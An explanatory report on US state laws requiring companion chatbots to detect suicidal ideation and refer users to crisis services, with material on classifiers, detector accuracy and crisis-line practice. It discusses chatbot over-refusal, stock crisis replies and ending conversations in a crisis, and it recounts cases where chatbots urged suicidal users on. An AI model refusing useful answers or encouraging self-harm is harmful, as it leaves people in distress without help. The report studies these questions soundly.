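# How legally required crisis protocols shape chatbot training and refusals

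## What a crisis protocol is and where it sits in a chatbot

A crisis protocol is an operator's documented procedure for detecting and responding to expressions of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The operator is the person or company that makes a chatbot available to users. The response usually starts with a referral notification, a message pointing the user to a crisis service such as 988, the US suicide and crisis lifeline. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws requiring such a protocol for companion chatbots, broadly those able to sustain a human-like relationship across conversations (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Operators implement the protocol through software, model training and sometimes staff, and can largely choose the mix.

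A chatbot user might type, "I just want everything to be over by Friday." The user could be a student in exam week, a novelist trying out a line for a character, or someone thinking about suicide. Even in the last case, the thoughts could range from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with a plan, all of which clinicians call suicidal ideation. What happens next depends on choices the operator made at several places in the system, some of them months before the message arrived.

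### Where an operator can act

One of those places is a written behaviour policy, which sets out which subjects the chatbot may discuss, what it must withhold and when it should refer someone to help. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, treats policy as a layer separate from the model and the product. An operator can rewrite a policy in an afternoon, but the chatbot's behaviour won't change until training, a prompt or a classifier puts the new rule into effect. The policy also determines which users the protocol covers. The protocol that Anthropic has published for its chatbot Claude covers people expressing distress, people asking how to help someone else, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. Under that policy, a novelist whose story centres on a suicide should get crisis resources, and only the student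 would get them by mistake. Outsiders can read the policy if the operator publishes it, and California's law requires operators to post details of their protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on chosen examples or rewards to change how it responds. Developers collect or write conversations resembling the one about Friday, mark the better replies and adjust the model towards them. This is the only layer that changes how the model generally responds, including how it words concern, whether it asks what happens on Friday, and whether it connects the remark with something the user wrote twenty messages earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to do the last of these. In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm,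 safe-response performance improved by 50%. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so a reader can't tell whether the model now fails rarely or often.

Training is slow, and it makes a good reply more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Saltz and Leibowicz report that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged difficulty keeping safeguards working as a conversation gets longer. Many operators can't retrain a model at all, because they rent it from another company. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer who surveyed the state laws, writes that whoever makes the bot available to users is still responsible for compliance, whichever model it runs on. These operators have to meet their duty through the remaining layers, which they can change without retraining the model.

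The system prompt is the quickest layer to edit. It consists of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that the model processes along with the user's words. It might tell the model to ask a gentle, direct question when a message could express a wish to die. According to the system card (a published safety report) for the models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that the models had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product. That change applies only to claude.ai, so another company running the same model in its own app would have to write its own instructions. A model can also follow an instruction loosely or stop following it.

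System prompts are also only partly public. In the core prompt it publishes, Anthropic tells Claude to decline only where helping would create a "concrete, specific risk of serious harm". But the software developer Simon Willison reports that the rules for ending a conversation are in a separate block that the company has not published. His evidence is Claude's own description of its instructions, which is weaker than a published text.

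A classifier is a model that scores a message or conversation for a category, such as self-harm risk, and triggers an action if the score exceeds a threshold. Anthropic describes the one on claude.ai as a small AI model that scans ongoing conversations. An operator can run a classifier on the user's input before the chatbot answers, or on the chatbot's output to catch a dangerous reply. Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta offers to developers, has a category for suicide and self-harm that developers can use to block replies encouraging either. Saltz and Leibowicz note that developers decide whether to switch it on.

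A classifier only produces a score, so another component has to act on it. One option is to add instructions to the system prompt for the rest of the exchange when the classifier is triggered. Anthropic calls this response steering and gives spam and malware as examples. The same mechanism could add guidance on distress.

A score also depends on how much text the classifier receives. If it gets one message at a time, it has only the line about Friday, but if it gets the whole conversation, it may also have the exam timetable that the student pasted in ten minutes earlier. OpenAI has added context from earlier conversations through "safety summaries", which are short notes that a separate model writes for rare, high-risk situations and that the system keeps for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy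 matters more here because an error in a note can affect how ChatGPT treats a later conversation.

The most visible action a classifier can set off is a banner, a panel in the interface that sits outside the chatbot's reply. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude's banner offers helplines and a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking. People write a banner's text in advance, so the phone number doesn't depend on what the model generates, and the operator can correct it in an ordinary software update. But because the text is fixed, it can't include a follow-up question about what the user meant by Friday, and the student, the novelist and the person in despair all see the same panel. A banner also doesn't guarantee that the model's reply beneath it is good.

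Human review is the slowest layer and the only one that uses human judgment. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a voluntary version, in which adult users can nominate a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small trained team then reviews the case and decides whether to send a brief alert without the transcript. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. Reviewers can consider details that an automated score misses, but they can review only a small fraction of conversations and must read very private material to do so. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a human helper.

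### Refusing information, refusing the subject, ending the conversation

The user asks for nothing in the line about Friday, so there is nothing to refuse yet. Suppose the user then asks for self-harm instructions. A refusal is a response that declines either to provide what was asked or to continue the subject, and these two kinds of refusal lead to very different conversations.

A chatbot that refuses information withholds the requested instructions but continues the conversation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do this while showing local crisis resources. The company's broader term is "safe completion", a response that leaves out the dangerous part of an answer but still helps the person.

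A chatbot can refuse to discuss suicide and self-harm at all. In 2025, Meta began blocking its chatbots from discussing these topics with teenagers and directing teenagers to expert resources instead (DRG News, 2025). Such a rule is easy to state and easy for an outsider to test, but it also produces over-refusal, meaning a refusal or stock warning where a useful answer would have been safe. For example, the chatbot refuses a sixteen-year-old who asks how to support a suicidal friend, just as it refuses one who asks for a suicide method.

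Ending the conversation goes further still, because the chatbot then stops replying on any subject. Google's published policy for Gemini comes close to this. As Saltz and Leibowicz summarize it, if a prompt scores as highly likely to concern self-harm, the system redirects to crisis results and does not continue. One argument for stopping is that safeguards weaken over long exchanges, and a closed conversation can't drift into encouraging self-harm. But Saltz and Leibowicz think stopping has a serious drawback, since cutting someone off in a crisis may itself do harm.

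The clinical evidence against hard stops, where a chatbot gives a helpline number and ends the conversation, concerns how people are referred to care. Among adolescents with depression and anxiety, a "warm handoff", in which a provider personally connects the patient to the next level of care, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold, so a phone number in a closed chat may not help them at all. None of this evidence measures what happens to users after a chatbot ends a conversation, so the case against hard stops rests on an analogy with human care. The analogy is reasonable, so an operator that wants to end conversations has the burden of showing that people reach help afterwards.

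A referral is a separate piece of text, often produced by a separate component, so its banner can appear above a full answer, a partial one, a refusal or a closing screen. A law that requires only detection and referral therefore leaves most of the conversation to the operator. If two companies show the same hotline number, but one continues the conversation and the other ends it, both have made the referral.

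### How to measure a detector

Someone must choose a threshold, the classifier score at which the system acts. An operator may set several, such as a low one for the banner and a much higher one for human review. Each threshold has four possible outcomes.

| | Person at risk | Person not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier flags** | True positive | False positive |
| **Classifier does not flag** | False negative (a missed case) | True negative |

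Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags, calculated from the left-hand column alone. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the detector leaves unflagged, calculated from the right-hand column. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, calculated from the top row.

Lowering a given classifier's threshold raises its sensitivity, so it catches more people at risk, but lowers its specificity, so it also flags more students who are only stressed about exams. Positive predictive value also depends on how rare true cases are, which the operator doesn't control. Most people chatting at any moment are not suicidal, so a small error rate among them can produce more false flags than true ones, even when sensitivity and specificity are both high. Outsiders therefore learn very little from a company that reports only one of these three figures.

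All three also depend on what counts as a true case. If a true case means a person at risk, flagging the novelist is a false positive. If it means any conversation where crisis resources might help, which is closer to Anthropic's policy, the same flag can be correct, and measured specificity rises with no change to the software. Waiting to see who dies by suicide wouldn't show which flags were correct either. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred high-risk people would die by suicide over a couple of years. They add that a person can move towards crisis and back within one conversation. Rather than by what people later do, detectors are therefore better judged by what people express, which is also what the state laws cover.

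### Which states require one

New York, California and Hawaii have chatbot laws in effect, and laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to have protocols that detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to crisis or mental health resources. Tobey and colleagues observe that the laws usually make such a protocol a condition of offering the chatbot in the state.

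Other counts differ slightly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gave a count of twelve by the middle of the year but named only eleven states, and Hawaii's bill was still awaiting signature. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) also lists enacted chatbot laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, which are not among the twelve.

The figure appears to have stayed the same through the autumn. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes new chatbot laws in New York and California, but both states were already on the list. Pennsylvania's House passed a bill in September, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026), and a Michigan bill had passed one chamber.

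Most of the laws apply to chatbots that keep up a relationship over repeated conversations. But Eichen reads the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as covering any publicly available service that primarily simulates human conversation, and Tobey and colleagues also read Connecticut's law broadly. In those states, a general-purpose assistant may be legally required to have a crisis protocol even if it wasn't designed as a companion.

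## The duty to detect and refer in California's SB 243 and New York's law

California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, also covers more than apps sold as companions. It applies to systems that give human-like responses and can meet "a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. TechNet and other trade groups opposed the definition while the bill was pending, asking whether a mock job interview would meet a social need. In *Companion chatbots* (2025), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that people already form intense attachments to general assistants, and cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

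The exemptions cover customer-service bots, simple voice assistants, and video-game characters that keep to the game and can't discuss self-harm or mental health. A game studio whose character keeps to the game can therefore remain exempt by making it unable to discuss those topics. Operators of other companion chatbots need a crisis protocol.

### What the California text requires

The central duty in the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), is that an operator must keep its chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator maintains a protocol "for preventing the ...". The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line, if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. These protections are the same for adults and minors.

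The clause combines a rule about the chatbot's output with a rule about the user's input. An operator needs one component that checks the user's messages to trigger the referral and another that controls the chatbot's replies. The clause doesn't use the word "detect", but an operator can't refer a user without first noticing what the user said.

The operator must make the referral whenever the user expresses such thoughts, with no allowance for reasonable mistakes. The legislature made such an allowance elsewhere in the same law, which originally required only "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit material for minors. On a strict reading, the operator breaches the law each time its classifier misses someone. The operator would answer that its duty is to maintain a protocol, and that one miss doesn't show it lacked one. The verb "maintains" supports that answer, but the family of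 a user who got no referral could point to the words "if the user expresses".

Operators must also publish "details on the protocol" on their websites and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) notes that the law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation", so developers have to decide for themselves which remarks count. Clinicians have questionnaires validated for people who agree to answer them, but that validation doesn't carry over to a classifier that reads whatever a user types. A careful developer could have clinicians label conversations against an established scale and then measure how often the classifier agrees with them, but a careless developer could also describe a list of keywords taken from a published study as evidence-based.

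Detection also raises privacy concerns, because operators may have to analyse and keep very sensitive conversations. The Forum thinks this could conflict with their obligations under privacy law. SB 243 bars personal information from the reports that operators send to the state, but it doesn't limit what they store.

Starting July 1, 2027, operators send those reports every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online. Each operator reports the number of referral notifications it issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. It also describes its protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation by users and to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation ...".

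### Whether the chatbot may talk about suicide

Read literally, a protocol that prohibits a response about suicidal ideation stops the chatbot from discussing the subject at all. "Remove" supports this reading because it is a content moderation term for taking down a post. The Assembly committee's staff read an earlier draft this way, writing that the protocol "must include immediate interruption of the interaction", but the enacted law doesn't contain those words. A commentary in Innovation & Tech Today also said that operators' protocols must at least interrupt or restrict conversations about suicide and self-harm.

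An operator can show the referral in a banner while the chatbot stays silent, and the banner is arguably a notification from the operator rather than a "companion chatbot response". This weakens the usual argument for letting the chatbot talk, which starts from the requirement that a user who expresses suicidal thoughts get some response.

The wording of the main duty is better evidence. If "suicide content" meant anything that mentions suicide, the law would forbid the notification it requires, because a referral to a suicide hotline mentions suicide. The term must mean something narrower, most plausibly material that encourages suicide or helps someone carry it out. The phrase about prohibiting a response appears in a list of things to report, and a legislature that wanted to ban the whole subject would probably have put the ban among the duties.

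The drafting history also supports the narrower meaning. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes a spring version with a protocol "for addressing" suicidal ideation expressed by a user and no rule on the chatbot's output. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), written for the last vote in September, describes a protocol for "preventing the production" of content. (The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an Assembly analysis of the same September version, kept the old wording.) Legislators evidently wanted to regulate what chatbots write, but the cases that committee staff had given them were mostly about encouragement, such as that of a Belgian man who died after a chatbot urged him to act on his suicidal thoughts.

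One of those cases shows how little a ban on discussing suicide might achieve. A fourteen-year-old in Florida told a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character that he thought about killing himself, and the character told him not to talk like that. On the night he died, he wrote that he would soon come home to her, and the character urged him to. Neither of those last messages mentions suicide, so a filter for the subject would probably have let both through. A system that connected them with his earlier disclosure might have detected the danger.

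There is also a constitutional argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed even the milder "addressing" version. It argued that the rule regulated speech by its content, which US courts permit only under a very demanding test, and that nobody could tell what would count as a sufficient protocol. A law that blocked helpful replies along with harmful ones would be even harder to defend, and courts tend to prefer readings that keep a law constitutional.

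California's 2026 law for children could support either a broad or a narrow reading of SB 243's protocol clause. It leaves that clause unchanged, but its own rule refers to a statement that "promotes" suicide, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The legislature may have been spelling out what it had meant all along, or it may have known that the older wording was broader. On balance, SB 243 lets a chatbot discuss suicide with a user, so long as it doesn't encourage or assist it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* points out that none of the state laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation, so even an operator that disagrees with this reading has to decide for itself when to stop.

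### What developers would train

A developer who thinks the law forbids a chatbot to discuss suicide or self-harm has a fairly easy job. The team collects messages that mention either subject, pairs each with the same short refusal and a phone number, and fine-tunes the model until it gives that reply reliably. It sets the input classifier's threshold low and adds an output filter that blocks any other reply on the subject, whether harmful or supportive. Testing is also easy because the expected reply is always the same.

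Stock crisis replies lead to over-refusal. A widow asking how to tell her children about her spouse's suicide gets one, and so does a student writing an essay on *Hamlet*. When a user says they want everything to be over by Friday, the model can't ask what they mean, so the developer has to choose between having it refuse and having it ignore the remark.

If the law allows a chatbot to discuss suicide, the developer needs examples of good conversations. Reviewers have to distinguish replies that support someone from replies that agree with their despair, and mark down any reply that supplies a method, however warm the rest is. The developer has to train the output filter to make the same distinction, and test the system with euphemism, fiction, ordinary sadness and very long exchanges. This takes more work than a stock refusal and leaves more ways to fail, because the model keeps producing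 replies that a plaintiff's lawyer could quote in court.

Because of that exposure, Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that chatbots will answer any hint of distress by spamming users with the 988 number or cutting them off. The statutory text requires neither, but the article is right that liability pushes operators in that direction. A missed expression of suicidal thinking can lead to a lawsuit, while SB 243 sets no penalty for a banner that interrupts a student who is only stressed about exams. An operator thinking mainly about liability would therefore lower its threshold for showing the banner.

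Two published protocols differ on whether the chatbot keeps talking after the system detects signs of self-harm. Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), which cites the California law, the chatbot Pi continues the conversation when the system detects content about suicide or self-harm. Pi acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek support and directs them to local crisis resources through a service provided by Throughline. MatchWell, a small operator that calls its adults-only chatbots Digital Twins, describes a different response in its *Safety Protocols* (2025). If its system detects "self-harm signals", it blocks the chatbot's reply and shows the user the 988 number and a crisis text line, with advice to contact emergency services in immediate danger.

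Both protocols meet the most concrete part of the duty, the referral. An outsider with a test account could check in a few minutes whether each chatbot behaves as its operator describes. It is harder to find out what triggers the response. "Self-harm signals" could mean a keyword list or a model that scores the whole conversation, and a duty to publish "details" doesn't clearly require an operator to disclose which method it uses, let alone how often that method is wrong.

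### New York's reasonable efforts

New York's duty, in Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, is much shorter and took effect on November 5, 2025, two months before California's. Section 1701, as printed in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" a user's suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm. The protocol must include detection and, "upon detection", a notification referring the user to 988, a crisis text line or another appropriate service.

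The two laws therefore treat a missed warning sign differently. Suppose a user writes that they would like to fall asleep and never wake up, and the classifier doesn't flag it. In California, the user has arguably expressed suicidal ideation and received no referral. New York requires a referral only once the system detects such a remark, so the dispute would be about whether the operator had made reasonable efforts to detect such remarks. New York operators thus have good reason to keep test results, error rates and a record of how they chose the classifier's threshold.

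Section 1701 contains no rule on what the chatbot may produce. If a chatbot showed the 988 number and then romanticised death, the state would have to argue that the operator had failed to make reasonable efforts at "addressing" the user's suicidal thoughts, and its whole case would depend on that word. A developer working from New York's text alone would put most of the effort into the classifier. The section doesn't encourage refusals or require better conversation. It also doesn't require operators to publish their protocols or count their referrals, so outsiders can test a chatbot's behaviour but have no official description to compare it with.

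New York's law also covers fewer systems. *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, by the lawyer Adine Mitrani, describes a covered companion as one that retains information from earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant that remembers its users but never asks how they feel could fall under California's law but not New York's.

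### Who can enforce the laws

California's SB 243 lets anyone who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law gives the attorney general no new enforcement power, though it preserves duties and remedies under other laws. It also doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so ten messages without a referral might count as ten violations or one. The $1,000 minimum matters more when the harm is real but hard to value than after a death, when actual damages would far exceed it.

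TechNet and its allies wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer. They argued that private suits punish trivial glitches and tend to end in settlements that other companies can't learn from. The second complaint has some merit for the public too, since a confidential settlement would leave the meaning of "preventing the production" unclear.

Under New York's law, Mitrani explains, the attorney general can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but the law doesn't expressly let users sue. TechNet preferred this arrangement. A full year in violation could cost an operator almost $5.5 million, which would go into a suicide prevention fund.

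No penalty or judgment under either law appears to have become public. The most direct evidence on California comes from industry groups, which wrote that SB 243 "has not yet been fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes their letter in July of that year. The groups had a motive to write this, because they were opposing a follow-up bill and arguing that it was too early to tighten the law. Still, the first annual reports were then a year away, and the committee's staff cited no case to the contrary.

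States can also act without a law of this kind. Kentucky, which isn't among the twelve, has sued Character.AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the complaint cites the suicides of two children and alleges that the platform failed to meaningfully intervene.

### What a count of referrals can show

The spring and summer drafts of SB 243 required more measurement than the final law. Operators would have had to report how many times they detected suicidal ideation by users, and how many times a chatbot itself brought up suicidal ideation or actions. Third-party auditors would have checked compliance regularly, and by July the draft also required a public summary of their findings. Industry groups objected that this would add significant costs without making users much safer. The Assembly committee's staff answered that audits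 would keep companies from "grading their own homework", and that the large developers already detected such messages and so presumably already counted them.

In September the legislature dropped the audits and both counts from the bill and substituted the number of referral notifications. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and called what remained "little more than value signaling". In its letter, the group criticized the loss of the audits and the wait until 2027, but none of its four main complaints was about the counts. The final Senate analysis included a letter from the California State Association of Psychiatrists praising the bill for tracking detected suicidal ideation, although the bill no longer required that tracking.

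A little arithmetic shows why the substitute is weak. Let *P* be the number of conversations in which a user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, and *N* the number of all other conversations. If the system issues one notification for each conversation it flags, then:

referrals = (sensitivity × *P*) + ((1 − specificity) × *N*)

The state will publish only the left-hand side. The public won't know any of the four quantities on the right, so very different detectors can produce the same figure. For example, two hypothetical operators might each have a million conversations a year.

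| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations expressing suicidal ideation or self-harm | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, followed by a referral | 1,800 | 800 |
| Of these, missed | 200 | 1,200 |
| Referrals in other conversations | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| **Referrals reported to the state** | **3,000** | **3,000** |

Operator A catches 90% of the conversations it should, and 60% of its referrals are correct. Operator B catches 40%, and about 27% of its referrals are correct. The state's website would show the same referral count for both. If Operator B lowered its threshold, its count would rise, but a reader couldn't tell whether it was finding more people in distress or interrupting more students.

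The report required by SB 243 may include "only the information listed" in the law, so an operator that wanted to add its total number of conversations or its error rates would have to publish them elsewhere. The law also doesn't define a notification, so a banner that reappears after each of ten messages could count as one referral or ten. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims sensibly advises each operator to standardise its definition of "referral", but two companies may well choose different definitions. The reported figure also includes notifications that users closed without reading.

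The California Department of Public Health (CDPH), which includes the Office of Suicide Prevention, expects the reports to help it understand "the scope and nuances of suicide-related issues" on these platforms and to inform further policy recommendations (CDPH, 2025). The protocol descriptions may help with the nuances, but a count that mixes true cases with false positives can't establish the scope.

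The measures that the legislature dropped also had problems. A count of detections mixes correct and mistaken flags, as a count of referrals does, although reporting both would have exposed an operator that detected far more cases than it referred. The count of chatbot-initiated mentions of suicide would have been the only figure about the chatbot's own conduct. But it would have counted a character that suggests suicide together with a model that gently asks a despairing user whether they are thinking about it. Crisis counsellors ask that question on purpose, but a company trying to keep the count low would have trained its model not to ask it.

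Losing the audits probably mattered more. The people a detector misses are all in conversations it didn't flag, so estimating its sensitivity means reading a sample of those conversations, which nobody outside the company can do without access. But the drafts required auditors to check compliance with the bill rather than the detector's accuracy, and some auditors might have only confirmed that a protocol existed and the banner worked. California's 2026 law brings independent audits back, but only for operators that let children use their chatbots.

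## How crisis lines assess risk and decide when to escalate

Counsellors on crisis lines often receive remarks as ambiguous as the one about Friday, and they respond by asking whether the person is thinking about suicide. The 988 lifeline requires counsellors to ask this in every conversation, even one that starts with exam stress. An operator that wants to copy an established procedure would probably start with the lifeline's, since it publishes most of its rules.

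### A contact with 988

More than 200 independent centres answer 988's calls, texts and chats. According to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, a call goes to a centre near the caller's approximate location, and a text goes to one that matches the phone's area code. If no local centre answers within about two minutes, or five for texts and chats, the contact moves to a national backup centre. People who call the number in a chatbot's banner enter this same queue. 988 has received 23.3 million contacts since July 2022, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

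Every centre needs a written policy consistent with 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). The counsellor builds rapport, then asks whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today. The counsellor also asks, "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?", which establishes whether it is safe to continue talking. The accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* (2024), recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages by text. Counsellors can use their own words if they get the same information.

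If someone says yes when asked about suicidal thoughts, the counsellor assesses their safety under four headings: desire (do they want to die?), intent (do they mean to act?), capability (could they?) and buffers (who or what is stopping them?). The answers help the counsellor distinguish someone who has wished to be dead for years but doesn't intend to act from someone who has decided to kill themselves that night.

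The counsellor spends much of the remaining conversation listening and helping the person make a safety plan. The plan covers warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people and professionals to contact, and how to make the surroundings safer. Ideally the person leaves with a written copy, and the counsellor offers a follow-up contact if the person needs one. People don't have to give their name, age or other identifying details to get this help, and 988 Lifeline (2025) tells centres to treat the conversation as support, not as screening for another programme.

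The guide defines risk as imminent when the person is very close to taking actions that could lead to their suicide. Someone who states a desire and an intent to die, and has the capability to act, may meet this definition. If the counsellor judges the risk to be imminent, they must try the least invasive option that would keep the person safe, such as a friend coming over or a visit from a mobile crisis team. As a last resort, the policy requires the counsellor to send police or an ambulance without the person's consent if the person is unwilling or unable to secure their own safety, or has already begun an attempt.

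A supervisor must be available at all hours for these decisions. Under the policy, counsellors would "ideally" get approval before a dispatch, but this isn't required. Afterwards, a supervisor must review every dispatch, preferably within 72 hours, and consider whether something less invasive could have worked. Centres write these rules into their own procedures. Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures*, for example, requires a safety assessment for anyone who indicates a risk of suicide.

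### How Crisis Text Line orders its queue

Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit whose volunteers answer texts, uses software before a counsellor is involved. According to its *Annual Trends* (2026), people contacted it more than 1.5 million times in 2025, and suicide was the issue texters under 18 discussed most. With that many texts, someone at serious risk could wait behind people whose need is less urgent.

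According to Crisis Text Line (2020), a new texter gets an automated message, and a machine-learning model then estimates how urgent their text is and places them in the queue. Texters who indicated a high risk reached a counsellor in 25 seconds on average. The model can pick up signs that a keyword list would miss. In conversations that ended with a call to the emergency services, a crying-face emoji was four times as likely to appear as the word "suicide".

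The counsellor then asks every texter about thoughts of suicide. If the texter says yes, the counsellor asks in turn whether they have a plan, whether they have the means to carry it out, and whether they expect to act within 24 to 48 hours. A texter who answers yes to every question works with the counsellor on a safety plan. If they can't agree on one, a clinically trained supervisor decides whether to call 911, and the counsellor keeps texting meanwhile.

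Mistakes by the triage model do little harm. A student wrongly ranked as high risk gets a counsellor sooner than necessary, and a few others wait slightly longer. A suicidal texter ranked too low waits longer, which could matter, but still reaches a person who will ask about suicide. When a chatbot classifier closes the conversation or alerts a parent, no person checks first, so a false positive could deprive the student of a useful answer or some privacy.

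Detection is also easier for the model because suicidal thoughts are common in the conversations it screens. According to Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), about 20% of conversations involved some level of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, about 82% of the flags from a hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be correct. On a general chatbot where two conversations in a thousand involved suicidal thoughts, about 3.5% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

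### What the Columbia scale measures

The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale gives clinicians and researchers a common way to interpret people's answers about suicide. It starts with yes/no questions about a person's worst suicidal thoughts over a period such as the past month, and the answers place those thoughts on one of five levels.

| Level | What the person reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead |
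| 2 | Thoughts of killing themselves, with nothing more specific |
| 3 | Thoughts that include a method, without intent to act |
| 4 | Some intent to act, without a specific plan |
| 5 | Intent to act and a specific plan |

Further questions cover how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can control them, why the person has them, and what deters the person from acting on them. Another part of the scale covers behaviour, including past attempts, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, and preparations.

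The scale works well for classifying what people report. Lindh, Waern and colleagues (2018), in *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, used it with 804 adults who had come to Swedish psychiatric emergency services after harming themselves. Agreement between interviewers ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, on the level of the worst thoughts and most of the follow-up questions, but was 0.63 for deterrents. *A Review of Suicide Risk Assessment Tools and Their Measured Psychometric Properties* reports that the original scale identified past attempts with 100% sensitivity and specificity.

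These assessments depend on what people are willing to tell an interviewer. Of the 29 patients in the Swedish group who denied having any suicidal thoughts in the past month, 12 had just attempted suicide.

A California operator might cite the five levels as its "evidence-based methods", but the scale was designed for someone who can ask follow-up questions. An annotator labeling a training conversation can't ask any, and the remark about Friday isn't enough to determine a level, so the annotator has to guess.

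### Predicting an attempt

Predicting a suicide attempt is much harder than classifying what someone has just said, though people often treat a high score as a forecast. The first validation paper, *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), found that adolescents whose worst thoughts had ever included an intent to act had four times the risk of a later attempt as those with a history of milder thoughts or general depression. This difference between groups gives some grounds for optimism about prediction, but it doesn't mean that a clinician can identify which individuals will make an attempt.

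Lindh and colleagues tested this by following their patients for six months, during which 165 of them attempted suicide or died by it. On a measure where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, the scale's total score reached 0.65. At one cut-off it had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 54%, which works out at roughly these numbers of patients:

| | Attempt within six months | No attempt |
|---|---|---|
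| **Score above the cut-off** | 114 | 293 |
| **Score below the cut-off** | 51 | 344 |

About 28% of the patients who scored above the cut-off went on to make an attempt. Flagging every patient, regardless of score, would have been right about 21% of the time, so the scale improved accuracy among flagged patients by seven percentage points. It also missed 51 people who went on to make an attempt.

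These patients had all just harmed themselves, so they differed little in ways the scale could measure. The scale can perform better in other groups. The Korean version predicted suicide attempts with 58.6% sensitivity and 79.6% specificity, and among people leaving an emergency department, a high score on the short screening version was associated with about ten times the odds of suicide over the next three months. But suicide is rare, so even a tenfold increase leaves the odds low. Across psychological scales, the pooled positive predictive value for suicide was only 5.5%.

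Melzer, Forkmann and Teismann (2024), in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, call the accuracy of suicide prediction "alarmingly poor" and note that several researchers now look to acute warning signs instead of long-term risk factors. Better signs may help, but prediction would remain difficult because death is rare even among people with serious thoughts of suicide. GAO cites estimates that 16.9 million Americans aged 12 and over had such thoughts in 2024, and about 49,000 people died by suicide in 2023. That is around one death for every 345 people with serious thoughts. A detector that correctly identified all 16.9 million would still provide almost no information about which of them would die.

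This weakens any operator's claim that its classifier predicts suicide, and the case for any rule that treats a high score as enough reason to call someone's parents or the police.

### Whether asking does harm

*Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reviews the evidence and concludes that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts, and that the common fear of putting the idea into someone's head is misplaced. In one small group of patients with bipolar disorder, 17 out of 20 said they hadn't found such conversations distressing. But in a 2015 survey of members of research ethics committees, 65% were concerned that suicide research might make participants' risk worse.

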